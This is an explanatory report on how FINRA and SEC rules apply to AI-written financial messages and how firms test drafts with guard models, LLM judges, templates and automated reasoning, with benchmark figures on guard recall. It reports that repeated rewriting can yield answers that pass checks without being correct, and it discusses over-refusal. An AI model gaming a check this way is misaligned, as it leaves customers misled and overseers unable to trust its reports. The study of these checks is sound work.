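The message "Move $10,000 into our growth fund, which returned 9% a year" involves the third and sixth factors, and also the fifth if the model has added the customer's cash balance. A notice that tax forms are ready to download involves almost none of them. A firm could send the fund message to a principal for review and rely on an automated check for the tax notice.

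To do this at volume, the firm has to sort messages before anyone has read them. It could sort by system, treating everything from the tax-forms assistant as low risk, but a customer might ask that assistant where to invest a refund. It could instead use a classifier to check each message for recommendations and performance claims. Any claim the classifier missed would bypass the principal, so the firm would need to know the recall of both the classifier and its output check. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the firm has vetted, tested and monitored them.

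The content standards would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. A principal would still have to review retail research reports before first use and approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA. FINRA would also stop distinguishing between static and interactive social media posts. Of the two, only static posts now need approval before use, a rule that is hard to apply to a post that only its author can edit but anyone can comment on.

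A less prominent part of FINRA's proposal would remove specific disclosure requirements for retail communications that recommend a security. Under the current rule, firms must disclose, for example, whether they make a market in the security (stand ready to buy and sell it) and whether the person who prepared the message has a financial interest in it. FINRA would instead rely on the general requirement to be fair and balanced, with a specific ban on unfair references to past recommendations. Instead of checking output for listed disclosures, firms would have to check its overall balance, which is much harder to automate.

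In the notice, FINRA also asks about "ephemeral system-generated communications", which are mainly factual messages, such as account balances, margin notifications, order updates, price alerts and receipts, that software produces without human involvement in the content. FINRA asks what makes them hard to supervise and keep records of, but has not proposed an exemption. If it creates one, the limit to factual content will matter for language models. "Your cash balance is $14,200" would fit the description. "Your cash balance is $14,200, which is more than most people need" also has no human author, but it includes an opinion that might lead the customer to invest.

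FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, mainly because the content standards and firms' responsibility would not change. But the standards and that responsibility determine what a firm must answer for after it sends a bad message. Whether more bad messages go out depends on how well the new checks perform compared with principals, and FINRA did not compare them in its preliminary assessment. Principals miss some problems, since about a tenth of the communications filed after first use in 2023–2025 were not fully compliant even though a principal must approve each one before filing. That figure doesn't show how many bad messages principals stopped.

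### The comment letters

Several commenters supported the change but wanted FINRA to be more specific. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, Gupta (2026), a model-risk practitioner writing in a personal capacity, argued that firms should supervise the model itself, and that pre-use approval versus risk-based review was the wrong debate. Gupta called reviewing one message out of ten thousand from a model "theater". Under Gupta's approach, firms would test the model before use for prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk disclosures. They would then monitor live output against set thresholds, send high-risk messages to a person, and have someone independent of the business challenge the results.

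This is probably the most practical of the suggestions, because it gives an examiner something to inspect. It would also catch a common fault more reliably than a principal who reads a few messages. But a model that passes its tests can still send a customer a misleading message, and the content standards apply to that message. Neither Gupta nor FINRA proposes an acceptable number of such failures.

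Matt Collins asked whether a firm must review every communication to assign it a risk category, or may rely on a documented sampling method. If sampling is allowed, he asked how FINRA would judge whether the firm had done enough. He also distinguished between keeping content and reviewing it, since a firm can archive every message without reading any. These questions are more pressing for AI text than for the podcasts and videos he also mentioned, because a model can produce much more of it.

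The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) objected to the second risk factor, the preparer's qualifications. It argued that when a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step all contribute to a message, the only person whose qualifications a firm can usefully assess is the one who signed it off. It asked FINRA to confirm that the factor applies to that person and to have firms record the person's name. ICFDT disclosed that it sells professional credentials, including one for people who oversee AI in investment work, but its point about authorship holds regardless. FINRA had already partly addressed this point by suggesting that firms may consider the qualifications of those who supervise, validate or review an AI tool, though this wording does not require them to do so.

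Others supported the proposal more straightforwardly. Sean Mannello, who supervises advertising at a firm, preferred a risk-focused approach over uniform review before use. The American Securities Association, a trade group, praised the proposal on the day comments closed, according to Targeted News Service.

State regulators and investors' lawyers had raised concerns in related consultations. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, responded to FINRA's broader rule review a year earlier by asking that any modernisation be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first (NASAA, 2025). Replacing a near-universal approval requirement with procedures that each firm designs is hard to describe as narrow. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed a separate amendment to Rule 2210 on performance projections,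 which it considers inherently misleading in most circumstances.

### After the comment period

Comments on FINRA's proposed change to pre-use approval closed on 11 September 2026. Before a proposal can become a rule, FINRA's Board must authorise it and FINRA must file it with the SEC, which then invites its own comments (FINRA, 2026). The change had not completed that process by early December, so firms still needed a principal's approval before using AI-written retail communications that promote or recommend something.

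The projections amendment shows how slow the process can be. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) traces the amendment from FINRA's first notice in February 2017 to the SEC's approval in October 2026. SEC staff had approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission stayed that approval within days. The last stage, from FINRA's new filing to approval, took about eight months.

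Under the amendment, brokers will be able to show projected performance or targeted returns if they explain the assumptions and risks, keep records of the source, and have procedures to ensure that the projection is relevant to its audience's likely finances and objectives. FINRA said that projections should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to a mass audience. Using a model to tell 40,000 savers what $10,000 will be worth in five years would therefore still cause problems for the broker. Because the audience affects whether a projection is acceptable, an output check now has to take into account who will receive the message.

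### The SEC and investment advisers

Investment advisers do not need a principal's approval for their advertisements. In 2019, the SEC proposed requiring advisers to have advertisements reviewed before use, but it left that requirement out of the Marketing Rule it adopted in 2020.

The SEC's Marketing Rule covers communications to more than one person that offer advisory services relating to securities. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that bulk emails and "algorithm-based messages" count even if each one nominally addresses a single person, provided that the adviser sends them widely. An adviser would therefore find it hard to argue that a campaign falls outside the rule because a model reworded each email. A truly individual reply may not be an advertisement, but the Investment Advisers Act's general ban on fraud still covers it. The rule excludes live, extemporaneous remarks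 only if they are oral, so a typed chatbot answer cannot qualify for the exclusion. It is arguable whether an AI voice agent's answer could.

The requirement to be able to substantiate material claims is harder to meet with generated text. A marketer who writes that a fund has beaten its benchmark in eight of ten years presumably has a source for the figure, but a model may produce the same sentence without one. The adviser would then need to find evidence for the claim or remove it. The simplest safeguard is to let the model use only figures from an approved list.

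Staff answers to firms' questions can change what a compliance check should look for. In March 2025, SEC staff said that an adviser could show the gross return of one investment in a portfolio without its net return, if it also prominently showed the whole portfolio's gross and net performance and met certain other conditions. A check that flagged every gross figure without a matching net figure would then wrongly flag messages that met those conditions.

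In February 2017, before modern language models existed, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, which manage portfolios using algorithms and often have little human contact with clients. The guidance advised them to explain how the algorithm works and what its limits are, to ask enough questions to support suitable advice, and to deal with inconsistent answers. For instance, if a client wants no risk of loss but chooses an aggressive portfolio, the robo-adviser should ask a follow-up question. A language model could ask that question more naturally than a fixed questionnaire, but it could also talk the client into an answer that resolves the inconsistency and produces a sale.

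In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics. Brokers and advisers would have had to examine technology they used to guide or predict investors' behaviour, identify conflicts of interest, and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. A model tuned to write whichever message produced the most trades would have been an obvious target. Critics objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and that firms could normally deal with conflicts partly through disclosure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Regulation Best Interest and advisers' fiduciary duty still apply to recommendations and advice, but neither specifically requires a firm to test what its messaging system has learned to optimise.

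SEC examiners can still ask whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether automated tools give advice that fits investors' profiles, and whether firms have controls to confirm this. All three were among the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026. Examination priorities indicate what examiners will focus on, but do not create new duties.

### Records of prompts and outputs

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications they send and receive relating to their "business as such", generally for three years. Rule 204-2 requires advisers to keep specified communications and their advertisements for five years. If a model writes a different email to each customer, the firm needs a copy of every email, because the template does not show what each customer received.

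It is less clear whether the firm must keep the prompt, meaning the instructions and data it gave the model. The customer does not receive the prompt, but it may contain the reasons for a recommendation or an employee's instruction to play down a risk. The phrase "business as such" was already a problem for firms before they used prompts, and SIFMA (2025), a trade association for the securities industry, asked FINRA to clarify which communications it covers. SIFMA then asked the SEC, in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), to update the record-keeping rules for brokers and advisers. Its requests included a uniform retention period of three years, according to *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. That would simplify compliance for firms registered as both, but it would shorten the time advisers must keep evidence about a generated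 message.

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The report does not require this, but a British firm would need much the same records to answer a complaint to the Ombudsman. The version record would also let a firm check whether other customers received similar bad advice from the same model.

Another gap is the treatment of drafts that an output check blocks. They never reach a customer, so a duty to keep sent communications does not obviously cover them, but a firm that deletes them loses its record of near misses. Notice 26-14 could indirectly encourage firms to keep them, because the proposed rule would require evidence that a firm had carried out its supervisory procedures. For an automated check, that evidence would probably include a log of what the check flagged and what happened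 next.

### Banks and lenders

Banking regulators supervise models mainly through guidance on model risk, which covers independent validation, documented limitations and continuing monitoring. According to Gupta, the current version is SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7. Banks that applied the old guidance to language models need to check how far the new guidance covers those models. For consumer credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that inaccurate chatbot answers could break the law, and in 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects. The underlying statutes and regulations still apply, including the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. A lender breaches this rule if its model writes "insufficient income"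 in the refusal letter when the actual reason was missed payments, even if the letter is clear and polite.

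## How firms check generated messages before customers see them

Suppose a customer asks her bank's app, "What should I do with my savings?", and a language model drafts this reply: "Your savings are losing value. Move £10,000 into our Growth ISA, which returned 9% a year, before April." The bank can try to prevent this draft by controlling what the model receives, and it can test the draft before she sees it. Only the tests are output checks, but fewer non-compliant drafts reach them if the earlier controls work.

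The table lists the controls in roughly the order firms apply them, and what each can do to help a message comply with the four kinds of rule.

| Control | Required wording | Factual accuracy | Overall balance | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router and query classifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Can divert requests for advice |
| Approved source text | Supplies wording | Supplies facts | Little | Nothing |
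| Instructions in the prompt | Encourage it | Encourage it | Encourage it | Encourage it |
| Templates and inserted disclosures | Enforce it | Enforce it for figures from a database | Help only where a person approved the whole text | Nothing |
| Classifier or LLM judge on the draft | Tests it | Tests it, given the records | Tests it, as a matter of judgement | Tests it, given the customer file |
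| Rule engine or automated reasoning | Tests it | Tests it against written rules | Nothing | Tests fixed limits, such as eligibility |
| Rewriting, refusal or handover | Can add it | Can correct errors | Can improve it | Needs more facts or an adviser |
| Logging and later sampling | Finds breaches afterwards | Finds breaches afterwards | Finds breaches afterwards | Finds breaches afterwards |

### Before the model writes

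A router is a classifier that sorts questions by topic. It might send a balance enquiry to ordinary code that looks up the figure, and "What should I do with my savings?" to a human adviser. If it sorts the savings question correctly, the model never drafts the Growth ISA message. But a customer may start with a factual question, such as what her savings account pays, and then ask, "Is that any good for someone like me?" A router that classifies only her first message will leave the second question with a system built to answer factual ones. Routers also don't help with email campaigns, which have no customer question to sort.

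The bank can also run a guard model on the question. In the simplest design that *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes, the guard labels each question as safe or assigns it a risk category, and the system gives a fixed refusal to any question not labelled safe. This can stop crude attempts to misuse the system, but the question doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer will break a financial rule. For example, a model could recommend an ISA when asked "What is an ISA?" and give a balanced explanation of risk when asked "Should I invest?"

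Ready-made risk categories also fit banks badly. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models, uses sixteen unsafe categories, including "Tailored Financial Advice". But a bank with permission to advise may give tailored advice if the advice is suitable. The policy in *Safe responses matter* (2026) bars such advice only "without a qualified person reviewing the information", but a classifier that receives only the text can't determine whether anyone has reviewed it.

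Next, the bank can limit the model to approved source text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a library of approved documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. For the Growth ISA, these would include the fund's charges and annual returns, so the model would have a source for the 9%. But it could still leave out the two losing years, which would make the reply unbalanced even though everything in it agreed with the factsheet.

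A model can retrieve the right documents and still give the wrong figures. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) tested a model on questions about companies' financial reports. With good retrieval alone, 52.4% of its answers were factually correct. The full system, which could also use a calculator, run code and search the web, reached 94.7%. Web search may account for some of that gain, but *VERAFI* attributes much of the original shortfall to calculation and reasoning errors after retrieval had succeeded. Questions about company accounts are harder than most questions about an ISA, so 52.4% is not an estimate of a bank chatbot's accuracy.

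Instructions in the prompt are the cheapest control. The bank can tell the model to include a risk warning, give no recommendations and use only the supplied figures. Such instructions can address all four kinds of rule but cannot enforce them, because the model may not follow the instructions. Writing the instructions in formal logic does not guarantee compliance either. Akinfaderin and Subramanian translated accounting and SEC requirements into logical rules and placed them in the prompt, but they acknowledge that the rules acted as "soft constraints". Adding the rules contributed 4.3 percentage points to the system's score.

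### Templates and inserted disclosures

The most reliable way to get required wording into a message is to have ordinary code put it there. The bank writes a template, the code fills in figures from a database, and the model writes only the parts left open, if any. The Growth ISA message might come out like this:

> Move £10,000 into our Growth ISA before April. The fund's value can fall as well as rise, and you may get back less than you invest. Its returns after charges for each year to 30 September were +30% in 2022, −15% in 2023, +28% in 2024, −6% in 2025 and +16% in 2026. These figures come from the bank's fund records. Past performance is not a reliable guide to future returns. Tax treatment depends on your circumstances and may change.

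The template has no slot for "Your savings are losing value", so the message no longer includes that claim. The code can also set the type size. But the message still includes an instruction to move £10,000, and nothing in the template establishes whether this customer should do so.

Code that inserts disclosures needs a rule for when to add them. If it adds them to every message that names the Growth ISA, a customer who asks how to change her monthly payment also gets five years of returns. Adding them only to messages about past performance requires the code to recognise those messages, and a search for "returned" near a percentage would find the original claim but miss "our investors have done nicely". Inserting a disclosure also doesn't correct the rest of the message. If the model has written "your money is safe with us", a warning underneath contradicts that sentence but leaves it in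 place.

The fund manager Vanguard has a tool that helps financial advisers write to clients. According to ThinkAdvisor's *New AI Tool Helps Advisors Write Custom Market Notes for Clients* (2025), it summarises Vanguard's most-read market articles, adjusts each summary to the client's financial knowledge, stage of life and preferred tone, and produces the necessary disclosures. This is a fairly safe use of a language model, because Vanguard has already published the underlying views and the adviser decides what to send. Vanguard has since added Expert Insights, which helps advisers communicate "the advantages of their clients' portfolios". Compliance is harder here, because a description of a portfolio's advantages must also cover its risks, and the right balance differs between portfolios.

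### Testing the draft

Simple word searches can run first. PwC recommends blocklists and "regulatory keyword maps", which link words to the rules they may trigger. The Growth ISA draft contains no obviously banned word, such as "guaranteed", but a keyword map could link "returned 9%" to the past-performance rules. Word searches are fast and predictable, but they miss most paraphrases.

A classifier or LLM judge can assess the whole draft. It could flag that the Growth ISA message mentions a return but no risk, that it gives no period for the 9%, and that "Move £10,000" may be a recommendation. It is the only automated control that can test overall balance, but its judgments can be wrong, so the bank has to measure their accuracy on labelled examples. The model also needs the fund's records to check the 9%, and the customer's file to assess whether she can afford a loss.

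Small engineering details can undermine these checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested a system that checks whether a text follows written instructions. The system wrongly approved 23 texts, all because GPT-4.1 changed the text it was supposed to copy into the checking program, and the changed version passed. A bank should use ordinary code to copy the exact draft into the check, and send the customer that same draft. If another model shortens or translates the message afterwards, the bank has to check it again.

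### Rule engines and automated reasoning

A rule engine is ordinary code that compares facts with written rules. Once software has extracted "9%" and "Growth ISA" from the draft, the engine can look up the fund's return and check whether the figures match. Automated reasoning goes further by testing whether a statement follows logically from a set of rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, sells this kind of check to firms. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works.

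First, a language model translates the firm's policy document into variables and logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. Suppose the bank's policy is that a customer may pay no more than £20,000 into ISAs in a tax year. The rule becomes:

paymentAllowed if and only if alreadyPaid + newPayment ≤ 20,000

After the chatbot drafts an answer, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables. If a customer asks whether she can put £10,000 into the Growth ISA and the draft reads "Yes", the premise is newPayment = 10,000 and the conclusion is that paymentAllowed is true. By default, three translations must agree. A program called a solver then checks the conclusion against the policy. The answer is valid if the policy and the premise together imply the conclusion, and invalid if they imply the opposite.

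Here they imply neither. The answer is right if she has already paid in £5,000 this year, which makes the total £15,000, but wrong if she has paid in £12,000, which makes it £22,000. The solver labels the answer "satisfiable", meaning it could be true, and returns an example of each case. The chatbot can then add "if you have paid no more than £10,000 into ISAs this tax year", which makes the answer valid. A judge that only read the draft might not have detected the missing condition.

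The method covers only what the firm has written as variables. If the bank created one for "mentions past performance" and another for "includes the warning", the check would catch the Growth ISA draft's missing warning. It would ignore "Your savings are losing value" unless that had a variable too. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims she can hand in homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. The check may find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The documentation also warns that exponents may cause the check to time out, so a bank should use ordinary code to calculate the fund's compound return. The check supports only US English, a drawback for a British bank.

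Translation into logic is the weak point, because a solver that reasons perfectly can still reach a wrong answer from a mistranslated sentence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then testing whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals an error, but equivalence is weaker evidence of a correct translation because both versions could contain the same misunderstanding.

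### How well automated reasoning performs

In a 2025 headline, AWS promised to *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* with its check. The figure resembles the 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues reported, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Soundness is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a check that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues tested the check three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. About a third of the answers were wrong or otherwise not valid. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

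The researchers treat an approval as the positive result. Converting their counts so that a wrong answer is the breach to be caught gives the following comparison with LLM judges:

| Check | Recall (wrong answers withheld) | False-positive rate (correct answers withheld) | Missed-breach rate (wrong answers among those approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reasoning, three translations agreeing | 98.2% | 85.1% | 5.6% |
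| LLM judge, three verdicts agreeing | 94.6% | 67.6% | 7.6% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 91.2% | 45.0% | 7.3% |

Automated reasoning let through the fewest wrong answers, 10 out of 558, but it also approved only 169 of 1,131 correct ones. A real chatbot would presumably get a smaller share of answers wrong than the test set did. If 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong and the same approval rates held, automated reasoning would approve about 143 answers, one of them wrong. The single judge would approve about 527, four of them wrong. The share of approved answers that were wrong would be similar, at 0.6% and 0.8%, but the judge would leave far fewer answers for the bank to rewrite or hand to staff. Automated reasoning is therefore better suited to checking a few high-stakes facts, such as eligibility or an interest rate, than to screening every reply.

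These results came from policies that nobody had corrected by hand. The researchers also created the errors by altering correct answers, and these may differ from the mistakes models really make. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers that were approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated wrongful approvals. People had to settle ambiguities in the policy, such as whether a passenger who travelled after a five-hour delay could still get a refund. Financial rules that use words like "fair" and "prominent" would need much more of this work, and probably no list of variables would be enough to judge a message's overall balance.

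Some financial firms already use AI agents supplied by PitCrew. An AWS case study reports that the agents clear marketing and social media posts in 30 seconds, compared with a three-day review queue. This is evidence of speed, but the case for replacing the queue also depends on whether the agents catch the problems that reviewers caught.

### What happens to a failed draft

A check's verdict has no effect until other software acts on it. For example, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks do not block answers. According to *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the firm's application decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer a question.

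Many drafts that fail a check can pass after rewriting. An and colleagues found that three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses. But repeated rewriting can also produce text that passes the check without being right. Their main test set included 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, a single LLM judge had approved answers to all 14, the three-verdict judge had approved nine, and automated reasoning had approved one. A bank that lets a model rewrite its drafts should limit the number of attempts and test the final version with a different check.

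Rewriting the Growth ISA draft could add the missing warning and the annual returns, but it could not make the recommendation suitable, because the bank doesn't know enough about the customer. The system would have to remove the recommendation, ask her about her finances, or refer her to an adviser. PwC suggests transferring the conversation to an employee automatically when the model's confidence is low or the customer shows signs of emotional stress or vulnerability. The employee needs to see the conversation so far, since the problem may be in an earlier answer.

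Finally, the bank logs the draft, each check's result and the message it sent, and staff later review a sample. FINRA suggests that firms store model outputs and have people validate and review them. This review comes too late for the customer who has already moved her £10,000, but it can find errors that every automated check missed, including patterns that appear only across many messages. The sample should include blocked drafts so that the bank can estimate how many good answers its checks are stopping.

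### Two systems in use

*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant at Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia. It had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. A guard model screens each request, a router identifies the customer's intention, and a specialised agent handles the request. For payments, the agent extracts the recipient and amount, code validates them, and the customer must approve the transfer before any money moves. The assistant answers product questions using RAG with the bank's approved material.

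The paper prints the prompts in full, which few firms do. The guard's eight categories cover risks such as crime, hate speech, privacy and attempts to manipulate the system. None covers promotion or financial advice, so "What should I do with my savings?" would probably pass. The prompt for product questions limits the model to the approved text, but a later instruction allows general financial questions to be answered from "common financial knowledge". A question about investing savings could fall under either instruction. The same prompt also calls for varied phrasing, which makes replies sound less repetitive but makes it harder to guarantee that required wording appears.

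Ryt Bank also reported that its production logs showed hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mainly in answers to product questions. It tolerates up to 2% for those answers and up to 0.5% for payments. These figures don't measure how often breaches are missed, because a true statement about past returns with no warning is a breach but not a hallucination. Customer confirmation can catch a RM10 payment to the wrong person, but customers can't easily tell whether a sentence about charges is correct. The bank discards prompts and model inferences at the end of each session, which protects privacy but would make a complaint about a misleading answer hard to investigate.

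Origin, an American investment adviser registered with the SEC, has an AI system that gives personal advice. Its *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning* explains that a router sends each question to an agent for spending, investing or planning, and ordinary code does the calculations. Customers must complete a suitability questionnaire before they receive personalised advice. The system runs 138 automated checks on each answer, covering numerical accuracy, suitability, disclosure and privacy, and uses language models to check one another's output. Origin keeps the audit logs for seven years. In *Should an AI Financial Advisor Be Regulated?*, the company says it runs the checks "not as a best effort, but as a compliance requirement".

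Origin's design addresses suitability much more directly than Ryt Bank's, which is appropriate because Origin gives investment advice. But Origin has not published how often the 138 checks miss an unsuitable answer or block a good one. It does report an average score of 98.3% on 6,000 questions in the style of the certified financial planner exam. This is evidence of financial knowledge, but a knowledgeable adviser can still recommend the wrong fund to someone who has not mentioned a debt. Origin's disclaimer also warns that recommendations may contain errors.

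Such technical accounts show how firms design their systems but seldom give error rates. Descriptions of larger firms' assistants tend to focus on features. *NatWest And Nvidia Enhance AI Spending Tools To Improve UX* (Faridi, 2026) reports that NatWest's assistant offers tailored guidance on spending by voice or text, and that the bank is working with the chip company Nvidia to improve the assistant's recognition of regional accents. Speech recognition matters for compliance because it comes before all the other controls. If the software transcribes "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand", the later checks will test an answer to the wrong question. Robinhood's assistant, Cortex, uses subscribers' portfolios to answer their questions, which makes the line between information and a recommendation especially important.

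The industry has guidance on testing. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026) calls for technical controls alongside human oversight and draws on the experience of banks such as HSBC and DBS. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, by Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, argues that traditional model validation methods fall short for generative AI and that independent staff should validate such assistants. If more banks published their validation results, outsiders could compare the assistants' designs.

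### Delay, streaming and refusals

The automated-reasoning check that An and colleagues tested added 5 to 15 seconds to an answer. That delay hardly matters for an email campaign, because a bank that ran 100 checks at once could check 40,000 emails in under two hours, even at 15 seconds each. In a live chat, 15 seconds is a long wait, and rewriting the message and checking it again could double it.

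Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing text as the model produces it, to make the delay less noticeable. This conflicts with checking the text first. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the system holds back one or more chunks of text until it has checked them. In asynchronous mode, it shows text while the checks run, so a customer may read a phrase such as "returned 9% a year" before the system can withdraw it.

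Even synchronous checking has a problem with disclosures, because the first chunk might contain the 9% and the last the risk warning. A check on the first chunk alone can't show whether the warning will follow, so it risks blocking a compliant message or passing a non-compliant one. The bank has to wait for the whole message to check any rule that depends on all of it, including nearly all the disclosure rules and the standard of overall balance. A bank could reasonably stream an explanation of how to reset a password and hold back anything that mentions an investment.

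Over-refusal, which means refusing questions the system could properly have answered, is harder to notice than delay. Suppose the bank's guard blocks every question containing "should I". It will stop some unlawful advice, but it will also refuse a customer who asks, "Should I tell you that I've changed my address?" *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* notes that a hard block can suppress useful answers when the guard and the main model have different aims, and considers designs in which the guard's output shapes the answer instead of replacing it. *Safe responses matter* proposes judging the drafted response as well as the question, so that a question that only sounds risky can still get a harmless answer. This takes more computation, since the model must write a draft that the bank may discard.

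Firms need to know how many legitimate questions their systems refuse to answer, and for which customers. Under the Consumer Duty, a customer who can't find out what it costs to leave a fund has had a poor outcome, even though a compliance department may consider the refusal safe because it contains no false claim.

Disclosures have a similar hidden drawback. The original Growth ISA message had 18 words, and the version from the template has about 70, of which eight make the offer. Each addition is there to meet a rule or guidance on fair promotion, but together they make a customer reading on her phone more likely to stop after "before April". A check can confirm that the warning is there, and the template can make it prominent, but neither can show that the customer read it or understood that her £10,000 might fall in value.

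### Whether models should write regulated wording at all

Some firms may decide that it is safest not to let a model write regulated wording at all. The model could instead interpret the customer's question and choose from a set of approved answers that already contain all the warnings, figures and recommendations. A compliance officer or principal could review each answer once, in full, including whether it is balanced. Every customer who received a given answer would see the same words, so if that answer turned out to be misleading, the firm would know whom to contact.

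Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, make a related argument for "compliance-by-construction", which means building rules and permitted steps into the structure of an AI agent so that it can't take steps in a forbidden order. Under this approach, the bank's software would be unable to show a recommendation until it had a completed suitability assessment. This prevents a class of errors that an output check would otherwise have to detect one by one. They still consider guardrails essential for errors of meaning, such as a badly worded sentence at the end of a correctly ordered process.

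BriefGlance's *Glia's AI Guarantee* (2026) reports that Glia, which supplies technology to more than 700 banks and credit unions, has promised in its contracts that its AI will show customers no hallucinations. Glia says its architecture makes this possible. The guarantee gives banks a claim against Glia if it fails, but it does not measure how often errors occur. A system can also mislead without inventing anything, for example by giving an accurate, approved answer about a cash ISA to a customer who asked about the Growth ISA.

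Templates also can't answer open questions. A customer may write, "I've got £14,200, I might lose my job in the spring, and my husband already has one of these. Is there a charge if I need the money back?" The approved answer about charges covers only part of this. Writing an answer for every combination of circumstances is impractical, since ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. If the system instead replies "please contact us", the customer has to join the telephone queue that the chatbot was meant to shorten. A language model can also explain a charge in simpler words when the approved explanation has confused someone, which serves the Duty's aim of consumer understanding.

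Firms can compromise by letting the model write the conversation and having code supply the regulated parts. For example, the model could acknowledge a customer's worry about her job, and the code could then insert the approved paragraph on exit charges with the current figures. This leaves less generated text to check, but that text can still break a rule. If the model introduces the paragraph with "Luckily, this fund would still work for you", it has added a personal recommendation, and the firm needs an output check to catch it.

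The case for templates is strong in a campaign like the Growth ISA email, because the bank chooses the subject and audience and knows in advance what it wants to say. Generation adds variety that customers don't need and the bank has to check. The case for generation is much stronger in customer service, where the customer chooses the subject and a fixed answer may not help.

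## Benchmark tests of classifiers that look for rule breaches

To know whether an output check would catch the Growth ISA message, a bank needs the check's recall and false-positive rate on similar messages. Researchers have measured both on several sets of financial text since 2025. General guard models missed most of the problems in these texts. A model trained on financial rules did much better, though its test came from the same source as its training data. Few of the test sets contain messages from a firm to a customer. On the set closest to a bank's marketing emails, the best model was right only two-thirds of the time.

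Many of these researchers report F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. It is easier to interpret next to the score of a check that flags everything. If a share b of the test items are breaches, that check has a precision of b and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

A classifier that flags every message as a breach gets an F1 score of about 10 when 5% of the messages are breaches, as in the bank's 1,000 messages. It gets 67 when 50% are breaches and 84 when 73% are. Benchmarks often have breach rates this high, so a classifier that scores 80 can be doing worse than one that flags everything.

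### General guard models on financial text

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether guard models built for general use could recognise the risks that matter to financial firms. The team, mostly from the financial data company Bloomberg, first drew up 14 risk categories for fund managers, brokers and the technology companies that supply them. Several, such as offensive language and personal data, would suit any business, but two are specific to finance. "Financial services misconduct" includes market manipulation, bribery and the misuse of non-public information. "Financial services impartiality" includes help with transactions, rankings, price forecasts, and answers about whether to buy, sell or hold an investment. This category is broader than personal recommendations, since it would include a forecast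 published to everyone. No category mentions a missing risk warning, so a bank would have to add that under one of the two categories left open for local law and particular products.

The data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to get bad answers out of systems. The systems answered financial questions using sources such as news and company filings. Annotators labelled the questions and answers, usually by majority vote of at least three people. They judged 5,898 of 10,400 questions unsafe, but only 772 of 7,340 answers. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guard should flag.

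Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guard models on this material: Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's AEGIS, and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each model first with its developer's list of risks, then with an expanded prompt that also described the main financial categories.

| Guard model and prompt | Recall, questions | Recall, answers | Precision, answers | False-positive rate, ordinary questions |
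|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, own list | 7% | 1% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, own list | 22% | 12% | 47% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, own list | 17% | 11% | 32% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, own list | 10% | 2% | 37% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 2% | 0% | 33% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 23% | 13% | 39% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 22% | 12% | 30% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 35% | 25% | 18% | 32.8% |

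An output check screens answers, and the best recall on answers was 25%, from ShieldGemma with the expanded prompt. However, more than four in five of its flags were wrong, and it also flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. Its F1 on answers was 21, while flagging every answer would have scored 19.

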